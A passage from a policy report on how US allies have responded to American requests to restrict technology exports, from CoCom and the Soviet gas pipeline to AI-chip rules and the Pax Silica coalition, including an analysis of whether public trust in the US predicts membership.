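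An institution is most vulnerable when the departing power controls something that nobody else can supply. The remaining members can cover a missing budget contribution if they are rich enough, but they cannot make a limit on nuclear weapons work while a major nuclear power ignores it. A limit on compute would face the same difficulty if the country with the leading AI developers left.

Exits sometimes spread, though they have not set off a general collapse in membership. In earlier research, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that contagion was one of the main drivers of withdrawal. In Schmidt's data, 350 of the 572 unilateral exits came after another state had left the same treaty, though these were spread over 65 years. The League of Nations had 58 members at its height and 23 when it dissolved in 1946. In January 2025 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the WHO, and about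 two weeks later Argentina announced that it would leave too.

No large group of American allies followed the United States in withdrawing. In May 2025 the WHO's remaining members adopted an agreement on preparing for pandemics without the United States. Arias and Bassan-Nygate also found that telling Argentines about the American exit from the Paris agreement had no meaningful effect on their support for the agreement. They conclude that one country's withdrawal is unlikely to set off a series of others. One survey in one country is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and it measured the opinions of voters, while governments make the decision. But the allies' behaviour so far is consistent with the claim.

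### Staying in the last agreement and signing the next

A leading state that breaks its commitments can lose support for new agreements even while existing ones keep their members. Leaving an agreement means giving up benefits a country already has, often after years of investment, and having to explain the decision. Declining to sign a new one is much easier and may attract no attention. A government can also sign but insist on safeguards, payment in advance or a shorter term. An ally that has lost confidence in the United States is therefore likely to stay in most of the agreements it has already joined and become more selective about new ones.

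Schmidt's results fit this pattern because he measures new ratifications. An institution can continue to function well after a state leaves, while that state finds it slightly harder to recruit partners elsewhere. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite a separate study finding that countries that left economic organisations were less likely to make bilateral trade agreements in the following year. That finding is harder to interpret, because a government that has just left an economic organisation may want fewer trade agreements.

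Doubt can also weaken a new agreement without preventing it. Myrick quotes the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo's argument that states will make fewer painful concessions if they think American commitments cannot survive a change of president. A weaker agreement that everyone signs would count as a success in Schmidt's data.

The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that twelve countries signed in 2016, shows how an ally may respond when a leading state withdraws from an agreement. Japan's government had pushed the agreement through parliament despite opposition from farmers, and completed ratification on 20 January 2017. Trump took office the same day and withdrew the United States three days later. Japan then helped lead the eleven remaining countries to a revised version, which they signed in 2018 after suspending 22 provisions, many of which the United States had wanted. Japan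 also continued to deal with the United States. In 2019, while Trump was threatening tariffs on Japanese cars, it signed a limited bilateral agreement that gave American farmers much of the access they would have had under the original one.

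## How did allies respond when the United States asked them to restrict technology sales?

When a government restricts technology sales, its own companies lose orders, and the restriction achieves little if a foreign competitor fills them. The same would be true of a limit on compute. The United States has asked allies for such restrictions since the late 1940s, usually while it controlled something they needed, such as aid, patented parts or chips. These cases are therefore closer precedents for an AI agreement than most wars and treaties.

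### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

The United States and six western European countries founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in January 1950. Japan and most of the rest of NATO soon joined. Members agreed to withhold weapons, nuclear materials and a list of civilian goods with military uses from communist countries. CoCom had no treaty and probably no written agreement of any kind, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress.

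American aid gave Washington its early leverage. In 1949 western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in aid from the United States, while its trade with eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. Under the Battle Act of 1951, countries that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc could lose American aid, but no president ever cut off aid under the act. American officials could approve an ally's sale as an exception, which gave the president grounds to continue the aid.

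The length of the industrial list followed perceived danger more closely than aid. By one estimate, the list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, although annual aid fell by more than half over those years. By August 1954, a year after the armistice, it was down to 170. The counts are rough, since one item can cover many products or few.

COCOM members bargained over the list of restricted items in periodic reviews. For the 1979 review, each government proposed additions and deletions at least four months in advance, other governments could make counterproposals, and members then settled a draft in two rounds. Most disputes concerned civilian goods with military uses. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable* (released in 2008) gives two tests for including an item: whether the Soviet Union could already make it, and what military use it might have.

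Every decision had to be unanimous, so any member could block a change to the list or a request to sell something on it. The Jamestown Foundation (2023) notes that the United States used this veto most often. In 1977, members considered 1,087 requests for exceptions and rejected 31, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. The United States also made the most requests, partly because American companies led the world in computers.

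American negotiators sometimes opened with demands they expected to trade away. *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc*, a 1984 press article reposted by Tech Insider, describes angry debate over about 100 American requests covering goods such as robots, personal computers and diesel engines. William Root, who had recently resigned from the State Department, said that making demands only to trade them away damaged American credibility and weakened discipline among Cocom members, whose compliance was voluntary.

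The allies' complaints in the 1970s were more about fairness and predictability than about American popularity. French companies needed a licence from Washington to resell goods they had bought under an American export licence, and French officials suspected the United States of delaying these resale licences to help its own companies. President Carter's decision in 1978 to block the sale of an American computer to the Soviet news agency puzzled West German officials. He reversed the decision the next year, but the contract eventually went to a French firm.

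Yet none of these governments wanted to abolish CoCom, and secrecy made it easier for them to remain members. German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that the organisation would probably collapse if parliaments had to ratify it. Over about thirty years, members used their right to override a CoCom decision in the national interest only about a dozen times.

The secrecy also made cheating easier. The CIA thought that perhaps CoCom's greatest limitation was its reliance on exporters to report their own sales. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. Congress later banned the company's products from the United States for three years, and Japan tightened its export laws.

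Allies could also tighten the controls in response to a threat, after a long period of loosening them. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting the Soviet Union exceptions to the general embargo, according to the National Academies. CoCom lasted until 1994.

### The Siberian gas pipeline

The most serious dispute over this trade took place largely outside CoCom. In the early 1980s, western European companies were supplying equipment for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to western Europe. The Reagan administration asked their governments to abandon the project. It argued that the pipeline would make NATO members vulnerable to a Soviet cut-off and earn the Soviet Union foreign currency to spend on Western technology.

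The allies had a lot to lose from restricting sales. *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982), a briefing for Congress, reported that equipment orders for this and other Soviet pipelines might total $10–15 billion in the first half of the 1980s, enough to decide whether some industries grew or shrank. European governments also wanted the gas to reduce their dependence on Middle Eastern oil. The administration suggested American coal and nuclear power as substitutes, but it was doubtful how much more coal American ports could ship.

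When Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The European allies reportedly had five hours' warning (Nephew 2019, *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy*). The ban stopped General Electric from exporting rotors that European manufacturers needed for the compressors on a Soviet gas pipeline.

The State Department then used the threat of wider sanctions to bargain. The CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30, 1981 Sanctions* (1982) records that the department opposed applying the ban to foreign subsidiaries and licensees while it was still seeking allied agreement. The Europeans made some concessions, with the European Community cutting imports from the Soviet Union by about $150 million and the industrial countries raising the interest rate on Soviet credit. Reagan wanted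 more, and in June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' overseas subsidiaries and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences.

The administration based its claim on the companies' licensing contracts, which required them to follow American rules when they sold the technology or its products to other countries (Congressional Research Service, 1982). French, British, Italian and West German companies defied the ban. The British government, led by Reagan's close ally Margaret Thatcher, ordered companies to honour their sales contracts, and France ordered the French subsidiary of an American company to deliver its compressors.

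Washington barred the companies that defied it from buying American oil and gas equipment, but soon looked for a way to end the dispute. A September 1982 newspaper report in Papers Past describes narrower penalties for the British firm John Brown, whose equipment was already being loaded by dockworkers in Scotland. In November Reagan lifted the sanctions after the allies agreed to study stricter controls on trade with the Soviet bloc, and the gas began to flow in 1984.

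Western Europe depended on American forces for its defence but still did not give way. The United States could hardly withdraw protection over a gas contract, especially when it needed Europe's consent to station new missiles there. It also did not fully control the technology, because the French company Alsthom-Atlantique had the facilities to make the rotors. And although the allies all feared the Soviet Union, many Europeans thought trade made it less dangerous.

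American standing was poor as well. Hundreds of thousands of Europeans had marched against the new missiles in late 1981. Reagan had also lifted an embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in April 1981, as he had promised American farmers, so he was asking Europeans to accept losses he had spared his own voters. An article in Riddle argues that this reluctance to bear costs undermined American credibility and doomed the sanctions. It gave the Europeans a good argument, but their contracts and their disagreement about trade would probably have been enough to doom the sanctions without it.

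### Huawei and Britain's 5G networks

From 2018 the Trump administration urged allies to exclude the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G mobile networks. It warned that the Chinese government could use Huawei's equipment to spy on them or disrupt their communications. Huawei's equipment was good and relatively cheap, and many operators had already installed it in their 4G networks.

Britain at first refused to ban Huawei entirely. In January 2020 Prime Minister Boris Johnson's government kept the company out of the most sensitive parts of the 5G network but let it supply up to 35 percent of the rest. American officials had warned that this could put intelligence-sharing at risk. The government judged that it could manage the security risk, and apparently did not think the United States would carry out the threat against its closest intelligence partner.

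Six months later Britain reversed the decision. In May 2020 the United States had barred chipmakers anywhere from using American equipment or software to make Huawei-designed chips without a licence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to switch to components whose security the centre could not vouch for. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and told operators to remove any they already had by the end of 2027. It estimated that its restrictions on Huawei would delay 5G by two to three years in total and cost up to £2 billion.

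British opinion of the United States worsened even as the government moved towards the American position on Huawei. Pew found that the share of Britons with a favourable view of the United States fell from 57 percent in 2019 to 41 percent in the summer of 2020. But the share with an unfavourable view of China rose from 55 to 74 percent over the same period. In March, 38 Conservative members of parliament had rebelled over Huawei, and China imposed a security law on Hong Kong two weeks before the British reversal. The American chip rule gave Johnson a technical reason for a change that many in his party already wanted, so it is hard to say whether the rule or the pressure from his party mattered more.

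Other governments' decisions suggest that fear of China mattered a great deal. Australia banned Huawei in August 2018, before the American campaign reached its height. India, which is not a treaty ally, left Huawei out of its 5G trials in 2021, a year after Chinese troops killed 20 Indian soldiers in a border clash. Germany, whose carmakers depended heavily on Chinese sales, resisted American warnings about intelligence-sharing. It reached an agreement with its telecom operators only in 2024 and gave them until the end of 2029 to replace some of the Chinese software.

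### Chip-making equipment from the Netherlands and Japan

In October 2022 the Biden administration barred American companies from selling China advanced chip-making equipment without a licence. If Dutch and Japanese competitors had supplied the equipment instead, the American companies would have lost sales and the controls would not have stopped China for long.

The Netherlands mattered mainly because of ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest features on the most advanced chips. ASML also leads the market for the previous generation, deep ultraviolet immersion machines, where its only serious competitor is Japan's Nikon. Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, dominates the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals and develop the pattern afterwards. With the Dutch and Japanese governments on its side, the United States could block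 most sales of this equipment. The bargaining was much simpler than in CoCom because neither ally had to wonder what a dozen other suppliers would do.

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023 but published no text. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion machines in September. Neither country's new rules named China. The Dutch trade minister had said her country would not simply copy the American controls, and both governments continued to make their own licensing decisions.

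The restrictions caused commercial losses, but smaller ones than first appeared. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023, as Chinese customers bought older models they could still get. China retaliated in July 2023 by requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips.

Public goodwill towards the United States may not explain these controls. Most people in both countries viewed it favourably in 2023, but the Netherlands had already made a larger concession to a much less popular president. After pressure from the first Trump administration, the Dutch government let ASML's licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China lapse in 2019, and the company has never sold one there. Few Dutch voters would have noticed the lapse, so the concession carried little political risk.

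Both governments also knew that Washington might act without them. ASML's most advanced machines contain a light source made in San Diego, and in October 2023 the United States extended its own controls to some older ASML machines that the Dutch rules did not cover. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those machines a year later. The pressure may return. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* describes the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 that would further restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China.

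### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which treated most allies as customers instead of fellow suppliers. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced AI chips almost freely. Most other countries faced a cap on their imports, and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, could get almost none.

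The tiers separated countries that thought of themselves as equal allies. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the middle tier. One was Poland, which had fought alongside the United States in Iraq and whose public was among the most pro-American in the world. A government in the middle tier could double its cap by signing an arrangement to align its export controls with American ones. The United States was in effect offering allies relief from its own restriction in return for their cooperation.

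Nobody knows how many allies would have accepted the rule, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says that the announcement came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. It is unclear how much the allies influenced the decision, since Nvidia, the main seller of the chips, had also lobbied hard against the rule, and the new president had his own plans for selling chips to Gulf states. The government did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026.

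### Chinese customers in third-country data centres

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced American chip may still be able to rent one in a foreign data centre. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule to close this loophole, effective three days later.

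The first part of the rule applies everywhere. A supplier needs an American licence to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides compute above a set threshold to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. If a data centre later starts serving such customers above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get one.

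The second part requires a licence for any shipment of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, which the United States considers likely routes for smuggling. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files the necessary reports. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* calls the result in Singapore a two-tier environment, in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google face fewer restrictions than local competitors. French officials made a similar complaint about CoCom licences nearly fifty years earlier.

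The United States did not ask these governments to agree. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties such as import restrictions and a lower status in the American export system. Of the countries involved, only Thailand is a US treaty ally, though Singapore is a close security partner.

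The two governments with the most developed data-centre industries in the region quickly gave way. Malaysia's second finance minister said, "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Malaysia had a lot at stake, since data-centre and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. A Malaysian bank estimated that the rule could cut economic growth in 2027 by up to 0.19 percentage points.

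Singapore's government said it was seeking "trusted access" for its companies, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. Its prime minister offered to help American officials carry out checks in the country, Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reported, though he noted that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. In this case, the smaller state had to defend its reputation. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson who said that Singapore takes its international reputation seriously.

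Their cooperation has little to do with American popularity. In a 2024 survey of officials, academics and businesspeople by Singapore's ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, three-quarters of Malaysian respondents said south-east Asia should side with China over the United States if it had to choose. Goodwill towards the United States did not protect a country from the rule either. Israel is one of the closest American partners, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that Israeli chip designers face immediate disruption unless they already have American approval, because a separate part of the rule excludes them from an easier route.

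### What joining means when the rules already apply

The United States extends its export controls abroad in two main ways. It claims authority over foreign-made goods that contain more than a certain share of American parts, and it can set that share at zero. It also claims authority over some goods that contain no American parts, if their makers used American technology or equipment. The United States used the second method to cut off Huawei's chip supply in 2020.

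A government facing such a rule bears a cost whether or not it joins. In the earlier invented example of a doubted leader and a prominent issue, joining was worth −2 to the ally and staying out was worth 0. If American rules impose 3 of the 4 units of compliance cost on the ally's companies anyway, and the ally gets nothing in return, staying out is worth −3. Joining is then the smaller loss, even though the ally trusts the leader no more than before and its voters are no less hostile.

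The government can still choose to help American officials enforce the rule, leave its companies to comply by themselves, or order them to disobey, as Britain and France did in 1982. Governments now find it harder to get companies to disobey. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the European Union forbade European companies to obey many of them, but most large companies left Iran rather than risk losing access to American customers and banks. Nephew nonetheless describes European cooperation on sanctions as brittle, because it depends heavily on American economic dominance, which may not last.

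Compliance of this kind is a poor measure of participation. Malaysian companies may obey the rule even if their government does not accept its purpose and has no say in its future. The United States also promises nothing in return, so it has no commitment to break. It issued the AI Diffusion Rule and abandoned it within four months, while governments in the middle tier could only protest and wait. An ally that never agreed to a restriction has less reason to keep following it if it finds another supplier.

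Other governments' consent becomes more important when the United States has to enforce its rules. American officials can track a shipment of chips more easily than they can find out who is renting them in a Malaysian data centre through a chain of shell companies. To identify the renters, they need company records, site visits and help from local police, and they have to help other governments in return. Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that American investigators did little to help with its own inquiry into suspected false declarations about server purchases, despite repeated requests.

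### Standing, dependence and threat compared

| Case | American request | Allies' loss | American standing there | Pressure or payment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1950–94 | Withhold strategic goods from communist countries | Exports to the East | Varied; complaints about fairness in the 1970s | Aid at first, later licences for American technology | Long cooperation, with constant disputes over the lists |
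| Pipeline, 1981–82 | Stop supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline | Orders, jobs and gas | Poor | Ban on parts, then penalties for companies | Defiance; the United States backed down |
| Huawei in Britain, 2020 | Exclude Huawei from 5G | Up to £2 billion and 2–3 years' delay | Poor and falling | Threat to intelligence-sharing, then chip controls | Partial refusal, then a ban |
| Chip equipment, 2023 | Restrict sales to China | Some Chinese sales; retaliation | Good, but poor at the time of the 2019 Dutch concession | Possible unilateral American controls | Both allies adopted their own controls |
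| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Accept tiers of access to chips | Capped imports for most countries | Mixed; very good in Poland | More chips for governments that aligned their controls | Protests; never enforced |
| Data-centre rule, 2026 | Comply with limits on Chinese customers | Data-centre business | Mixed; weak in Malaysia | Licences and threatened trade penalties | Early promises to comply or help with checks |

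Dependence on the United States matches these outcomes best, if it means dependence on something no other country can soon supply. Malaysia and Singapore cannot replace Nvidia's chips, and Huawei could not replace the chips it lost in 2020. In 1982 western Europe relied on the United States for its defence, but it had another source of turbine rotors and went ahead with the Soviet gas pipeline. Dependence explains less about the Netherlands because, although ASML needed American parts, the country had a monopoly of its own to bargain with.

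Threat perception is a close second, and it better explains how willingly an ally takes part. It fits the growth of CoCom's list during the Korean War and Australia and Germany's different responses to Huawei. In 1982, however, a general fear of the adversary was not enough. The allies had to believe that the particular sale was dangerous, and they did not agree that buying Soviet gas would make them less safe.

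Of the possible explanations, the president's popularity fits the outcomes worst. Britain defied an unpopular president in 1982 but yielded to another in 2020, and the Dutch made concessions to both Trump and Biden. Six cases cannot show that popularity had no effect, particularly since most of these decisions attracted much less public attention than the Iraq war.

The disputes do repeatedly involve a narrower kind of standing, which is whether allies believe the United States is restricting trade for security or to help its own companies. The French questioned its motives over CoCom licences, and the grain sales gave allies reason to question them over the pipeline. The exemption for American-owned data centres now gives Singapore reason to do the same. Polls about whether people like the United States do not measure this suspicion, which may matter more than popularity to the trade officials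 and companies that have to make a restriction work.

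## Does US standing explain who has joined its AI agreements?

Governments choose whether to join Pax Silica, whereas American officials could issue the November 2026 data-centre rule without other governments signing on. Pax Silica grew from about six member states in December 2025 to 26 signatories by late November 2026, even though opinion of the United States was falling in many countries.

### American standing in 2026

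*Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) presents the fullest recent evidence. It reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 42,151 people in 36 countries and territories, conducted between 8 February and 13 May 2026. The results below are medians across the 36 places.

A median of 23 percent had confidence in President Trump to do the right thing in world affairs, compared with 34 percent for China's Xi Jinping and 31 percent for Russia's Vladimir Putin. A median of 37 percent had a favourable view of the United States. Somewhat more, 47 percent, called it a reliable partner, while about 50 percent called it unreliable, according to Axios' *Trump's America gets global side-eye* (2026).

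The share of people who call the United States reliable has fallen sharply among its oldest allies since Pew last asked in 2022. It fell from 83 to 35 percent in Canada, 83 to 39 percent in Germany, 62 to 27 percent in France, and 82 to 49 percent in Britain. The largest fall was in Sweden, from 83 to 31 percent. But the share rose from 59 to 65 percent in Hungary and stayed above 80 percent in Israel.

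Some of these comparisons are inexact because Pew changed how it conducted interviews in Australia, Hungary, Italy and Poland. The figures may also partly reflect anger about the US and Israeli war with Iran, which began on 28 February. Wike and colleagues found signs that views of the United States worsened in some countries as the fighting went on.

Pew asked whether the United States is a reliable partner, but not whether it would keep any particular promise. Still, respondents evidently distinguished between thinking the country reliable and liking it. In Singapore, 34 percent viewed the United States favourably and 51 percent thought it reliable. In Australia, the figures were 24 and 37 percent.

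Pew Research Center asked about AI directly in an earlier survey of 25 countries, *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, published in October 2025. A median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37 percent trusted the United States, and 27 percent trusted China.

In every foreign country in that survey, people who viewed the United States favourably were more likely to trust it to regulate AI. The gap was very wide in Turkey, where 57 percent of those with a favourable view trusted it and 12 percent of the others did. Trust also varied with political ideology. In Australia, 53 percent of people on the right trusted the United States, compared with 15 percent on the left.

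One likely reason for this pattern is that most people know little about how any government regulates AI, so they answer from their general impression of the country. If so, a popular American president could raise trust in American AI policy without changing it. The link could also work the other way for some people, if dislike of American technology companies lowers their opinion of the country.

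### How Pax Silica grew

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on securing the supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips. Reports disagree about who signed first. VOA (2026) lists the United States, Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel, but Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. Other accounts of the December meeting count Britain among the founders. Some reports probably confuse governments that attended the meeting with those that signed.

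The United Arab Emirates also joined in January, and India in February. The largest expansion came at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists ten new partners: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. They brought the total to 24. Taiwan, which most countries do not recognise as a state, endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

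The United States and 34 others also signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership at the June summit. Reports often confuse this number with the number of Pax Silica members, but at least eleven of the 35 signatories were not members.

On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The nine were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. A News, citing the Financial Times, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week. It is unclear whether they did. After the summit in Shenzhen later that week, The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* still gave the declaration ten signatories, though it put Pax Silica's total membership at 26 and did not name the two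 newest members.

### What the signatories agreed to

None of these texts requires a government to stop selling anything. The founding declaration encourages cooperation on the "strategic stacks" of the technology supply chain. American officials said the declaration was meant to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure a country.

The June statement commits its signatories to even less. It favours a pro-growth approach to AI. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, presented it as a rejection of starting with regulation, and The National quoted him as saying that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". A government could sign this and still regulate AI heavily. The European Union belongs to Pax Silica and has the AI Act, the most extensive AI law in the democratic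 world.

The San Francisco Declaration is more specific. The signatories state a shared understanding of two things they need to protect. Sky News Arabia's *درع دولي لتقنيات المستقبل.. ما هو "إعلان سان فرانسيسكو"؟* sets out both definitions:

- Sensitive technologies are the goods, software, materials, components, knowledge and means of production that AI supply chains need, where theft or transfer to a hostile party would bring a military or intelligence advantage or economic leverage.
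- Critical infrastructure is the physical and digital systems that support those supply chains, including ports, transport, communications and energy, where disruption or hostile control would cause serious harm.

These definitions are broad enough to cover most of a modern economy, but governments' obligations are much vaguer. In the text that Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces, the signatories stress cooperation in enforcing their "respective policies", so each country keeps its own rules. They also resolve to set up working groups, and five are proposed, on policies that favour innovation, the adoption of AI in key industries, supply-chain cooperation, supply-chain security hubs, and security and resilience.

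The declaration contains no common list of controlled technologies and no binding export restrictions, as iFeng's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) points out. CoCom had no treaty either, but its members had a detailed list to apply. Pax Silica could move toward such a list through its working groups. For now, signatories accept a description of the problem and agree to further meetings.

Pax Silica therefore falls between a declaration and nominal membership on the scale of depth used for earlier agreements. This makes it a poor test of whether allies would accept an AI agreement that required sacrifices, but it can still show whether low trust in the United States keeps governments from associating with it at all.

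### Did countries with more trusting publics join?

Eight of the 18 places above the median for reliability in Pew's survey had joined Pax Silica in their own right by June: Israel, the Philippines, Japan, India, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and Greece. Six of the 18 below the median had joined: Chile, the Netherlands, Germany, Argentina, Australia and Sweden.

Members make up 44 percent of the more trusting half and 33 percent of the less trusting half, a difference of only two countries. If membership had nothing to do with trust, a gap at least this large would still appear about 73 percent of the time. Dividing the places by favourable opinion of the United States instead also puts eight members in the upper half and six in the lower.

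The table shows the figures for some members and some notable absentees.

| Country | Favourable view of US, 2026 | US reliable, 2022 | US reliable, 2026 | In Pax Silica by June | Among the ten San Francisco signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 81% | 83% | 87% | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | 50% | 76% | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | 45% | 83% | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Poland | 49% | 85% | 57% | Only through the EU | No |
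| Singapore | 34% | 68% | 51% | Yes | Yes |
| Britain | 41% | 82% | 49% | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands | 25% | 88% | 41% | Yes | No |
| Germany | 27% | 83% | 39% | Yes | No |
| Australia | 24% | 79% | 37% | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | 33% | 83% | 35% | No | No |
| Sweden | 19% | 83% | 31% | Yes | No |
| France | 27% | 62% | 27% | Only through the EU | No |

The small difference in membership depends on how one treats countries in the European Union. France, Italy, Spain, Poland and Hungary were not members individually, but the EU was. Counting them as members nearly eliminates the difference, with ten members in the more trusting half of countries and nine in the less trusting half.

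The size of the recent fall in trust does not appear to explain who joined either. In the seventeen countries where Pew has figures for both 2022 and 2026, the share of people calling the United States reliable fell by an average of 28 percentage points in the ten that joined in their own right and 29 points in the seven that did not.

Countries that joined early tended to have more trusting publics than those that joined later. Nine of the surveyed countries had joined before the June summit, and seven of those had relatively trusting publics. Five more joined in June, and only Greece was in the more trusting half. Trust may have affected who joined early, but it is at least as likely that Washington started with its closest technology partners in Asia, where trust in the United States had fallen less than in Europe. The June group decided to join after the survey, so joining could not have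 changed the answers. The results for that group do not support the idea that governments needed a trusting public.

The San Francisco Declaration seems to show a stronger pattern, but three expected signatures would mostly erase it. Six of the eighteen countries with more trusting publics were original signatories, compared with only one of the eighteen with less trusting publics, Australia. A split that uneven would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time. The signing took place at an event for Pax Silica's founders, so other members may not have had the same opportunity to sign. If Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands signed as expected, the totals would become six and four.

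Countries with a US defence treaty, such as Japan, face different choices from countries without one, such as Kenya, so it also helps to compare treaty allies only with each other. Pew surveyed seventeen of these allies, in NATO and the Asia-Pacific. On average, 49 percent of respondents called the United States reliable in the nine that had joined Pax Silica, compared with about 39 percent in the eight that had not. This is the result most favourable to the idea that standing matters, but with so few countries the difference could easily be due to chance. A good part of the difference also comes from Turkey, which had not joined and where 10 percent called the United States reliable.

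Comparisons this small can rule out only a very strong effect. They show that public distrust of the US does not prevent a government from joining and that public trust does not guarantee that it will. US standing could still have a moderate influence that other reasons for joining have hidden. The June joint statement might have provided a larger sample, but reports of it give the number of signatories without naming them all.

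### Why governments joined anyway

Washington partly chose the members of Pax Silica, which supporters call a "coalition of capabilities". Jerusalem Strategic Tribune describes what different partners contribute. Japan makes specialised chemicals, South Korea makes memory chips, and the Netherlands makes the machines that print circuits on chips. The Gulf states have energy and money, while Australia and the Nordic countries have minerals.

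This helps to explain why some of the most pro-American countries in the survey, Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria, had not joined by June. In Kenya 83 percent of people called the United States a reliable partner, as did 66 percent in Ghana and 64 percent in Nigeria. But these countries have much smaller roles in the chip supply chain, and Washington may never have invited them. A fair comparison would count only invited countries, and there is no public list of those.

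India shows how selection can change the politics of joining. It was not among the December founders, and the opposition Congress party presented this as evidence that Prime Minister Narendra Modi's relationship with Trump had gone wrong. India joined two months later, soon after the two countries settled a tariff dispute. Staying out was embarrassing at home, and the government could present association with the United States as a success. Indian opinion was not especially hostile, with 57 percent calling the United States reliable.

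The light demands of membership probably explain more than US standing does. Complying with these agreements takes almost no effort or money, and joining does a government almost no political harm at home. Under the rule for joining set out earlier, a government can therefore gain from signing even if it doubts that the United States will do its part.

Members' behaviour is consistent with this. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization, a rival body based in Shanghai. The prime ministers of Australia and Singapore met Chinese leaders within days of the San Francisco signing, according to The Standard. Australia agreed to an AI dialogue with China on safety and governance, and Singapore's Lawrence Wong spoke of cooperation in healthcare and manufacturing. Neither government seems to have thought that signing required it to limit its dealings with China.

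Low salience is harder to establish because the evidence is indirect. Pax Silica is a non-binding declaration, which does not normally need a parliamentary vote like Turkey's over Iraq, and most of the coverage was in the business and technology press. Both facts suggest that few voters noticed it, but there seems to be no count of press coverage like the one Goldsmith and Horiuchi made for the Iraq war.

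Access to technology and money is a more concrete motive. When The National reported the UAE's signature in San Francisco, it noted the country's agreement with Washington to build a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The two governments also held the first meeting of a joint working group on AI in April. Israel is due to host a large semiconductor project under a 99-year lease. Panama joined in June and is the first test site for Pax Pass, a system to speed up shipments of chips and other AI goods through ports.

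On 1 July the State Department also invited applications for direct funding through three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, which are small sums compared with the cost of a data centre. Easier access to American chips and investment is a larger benefit, but it can't be measured from the texts because none of the texts includes a promise of it.

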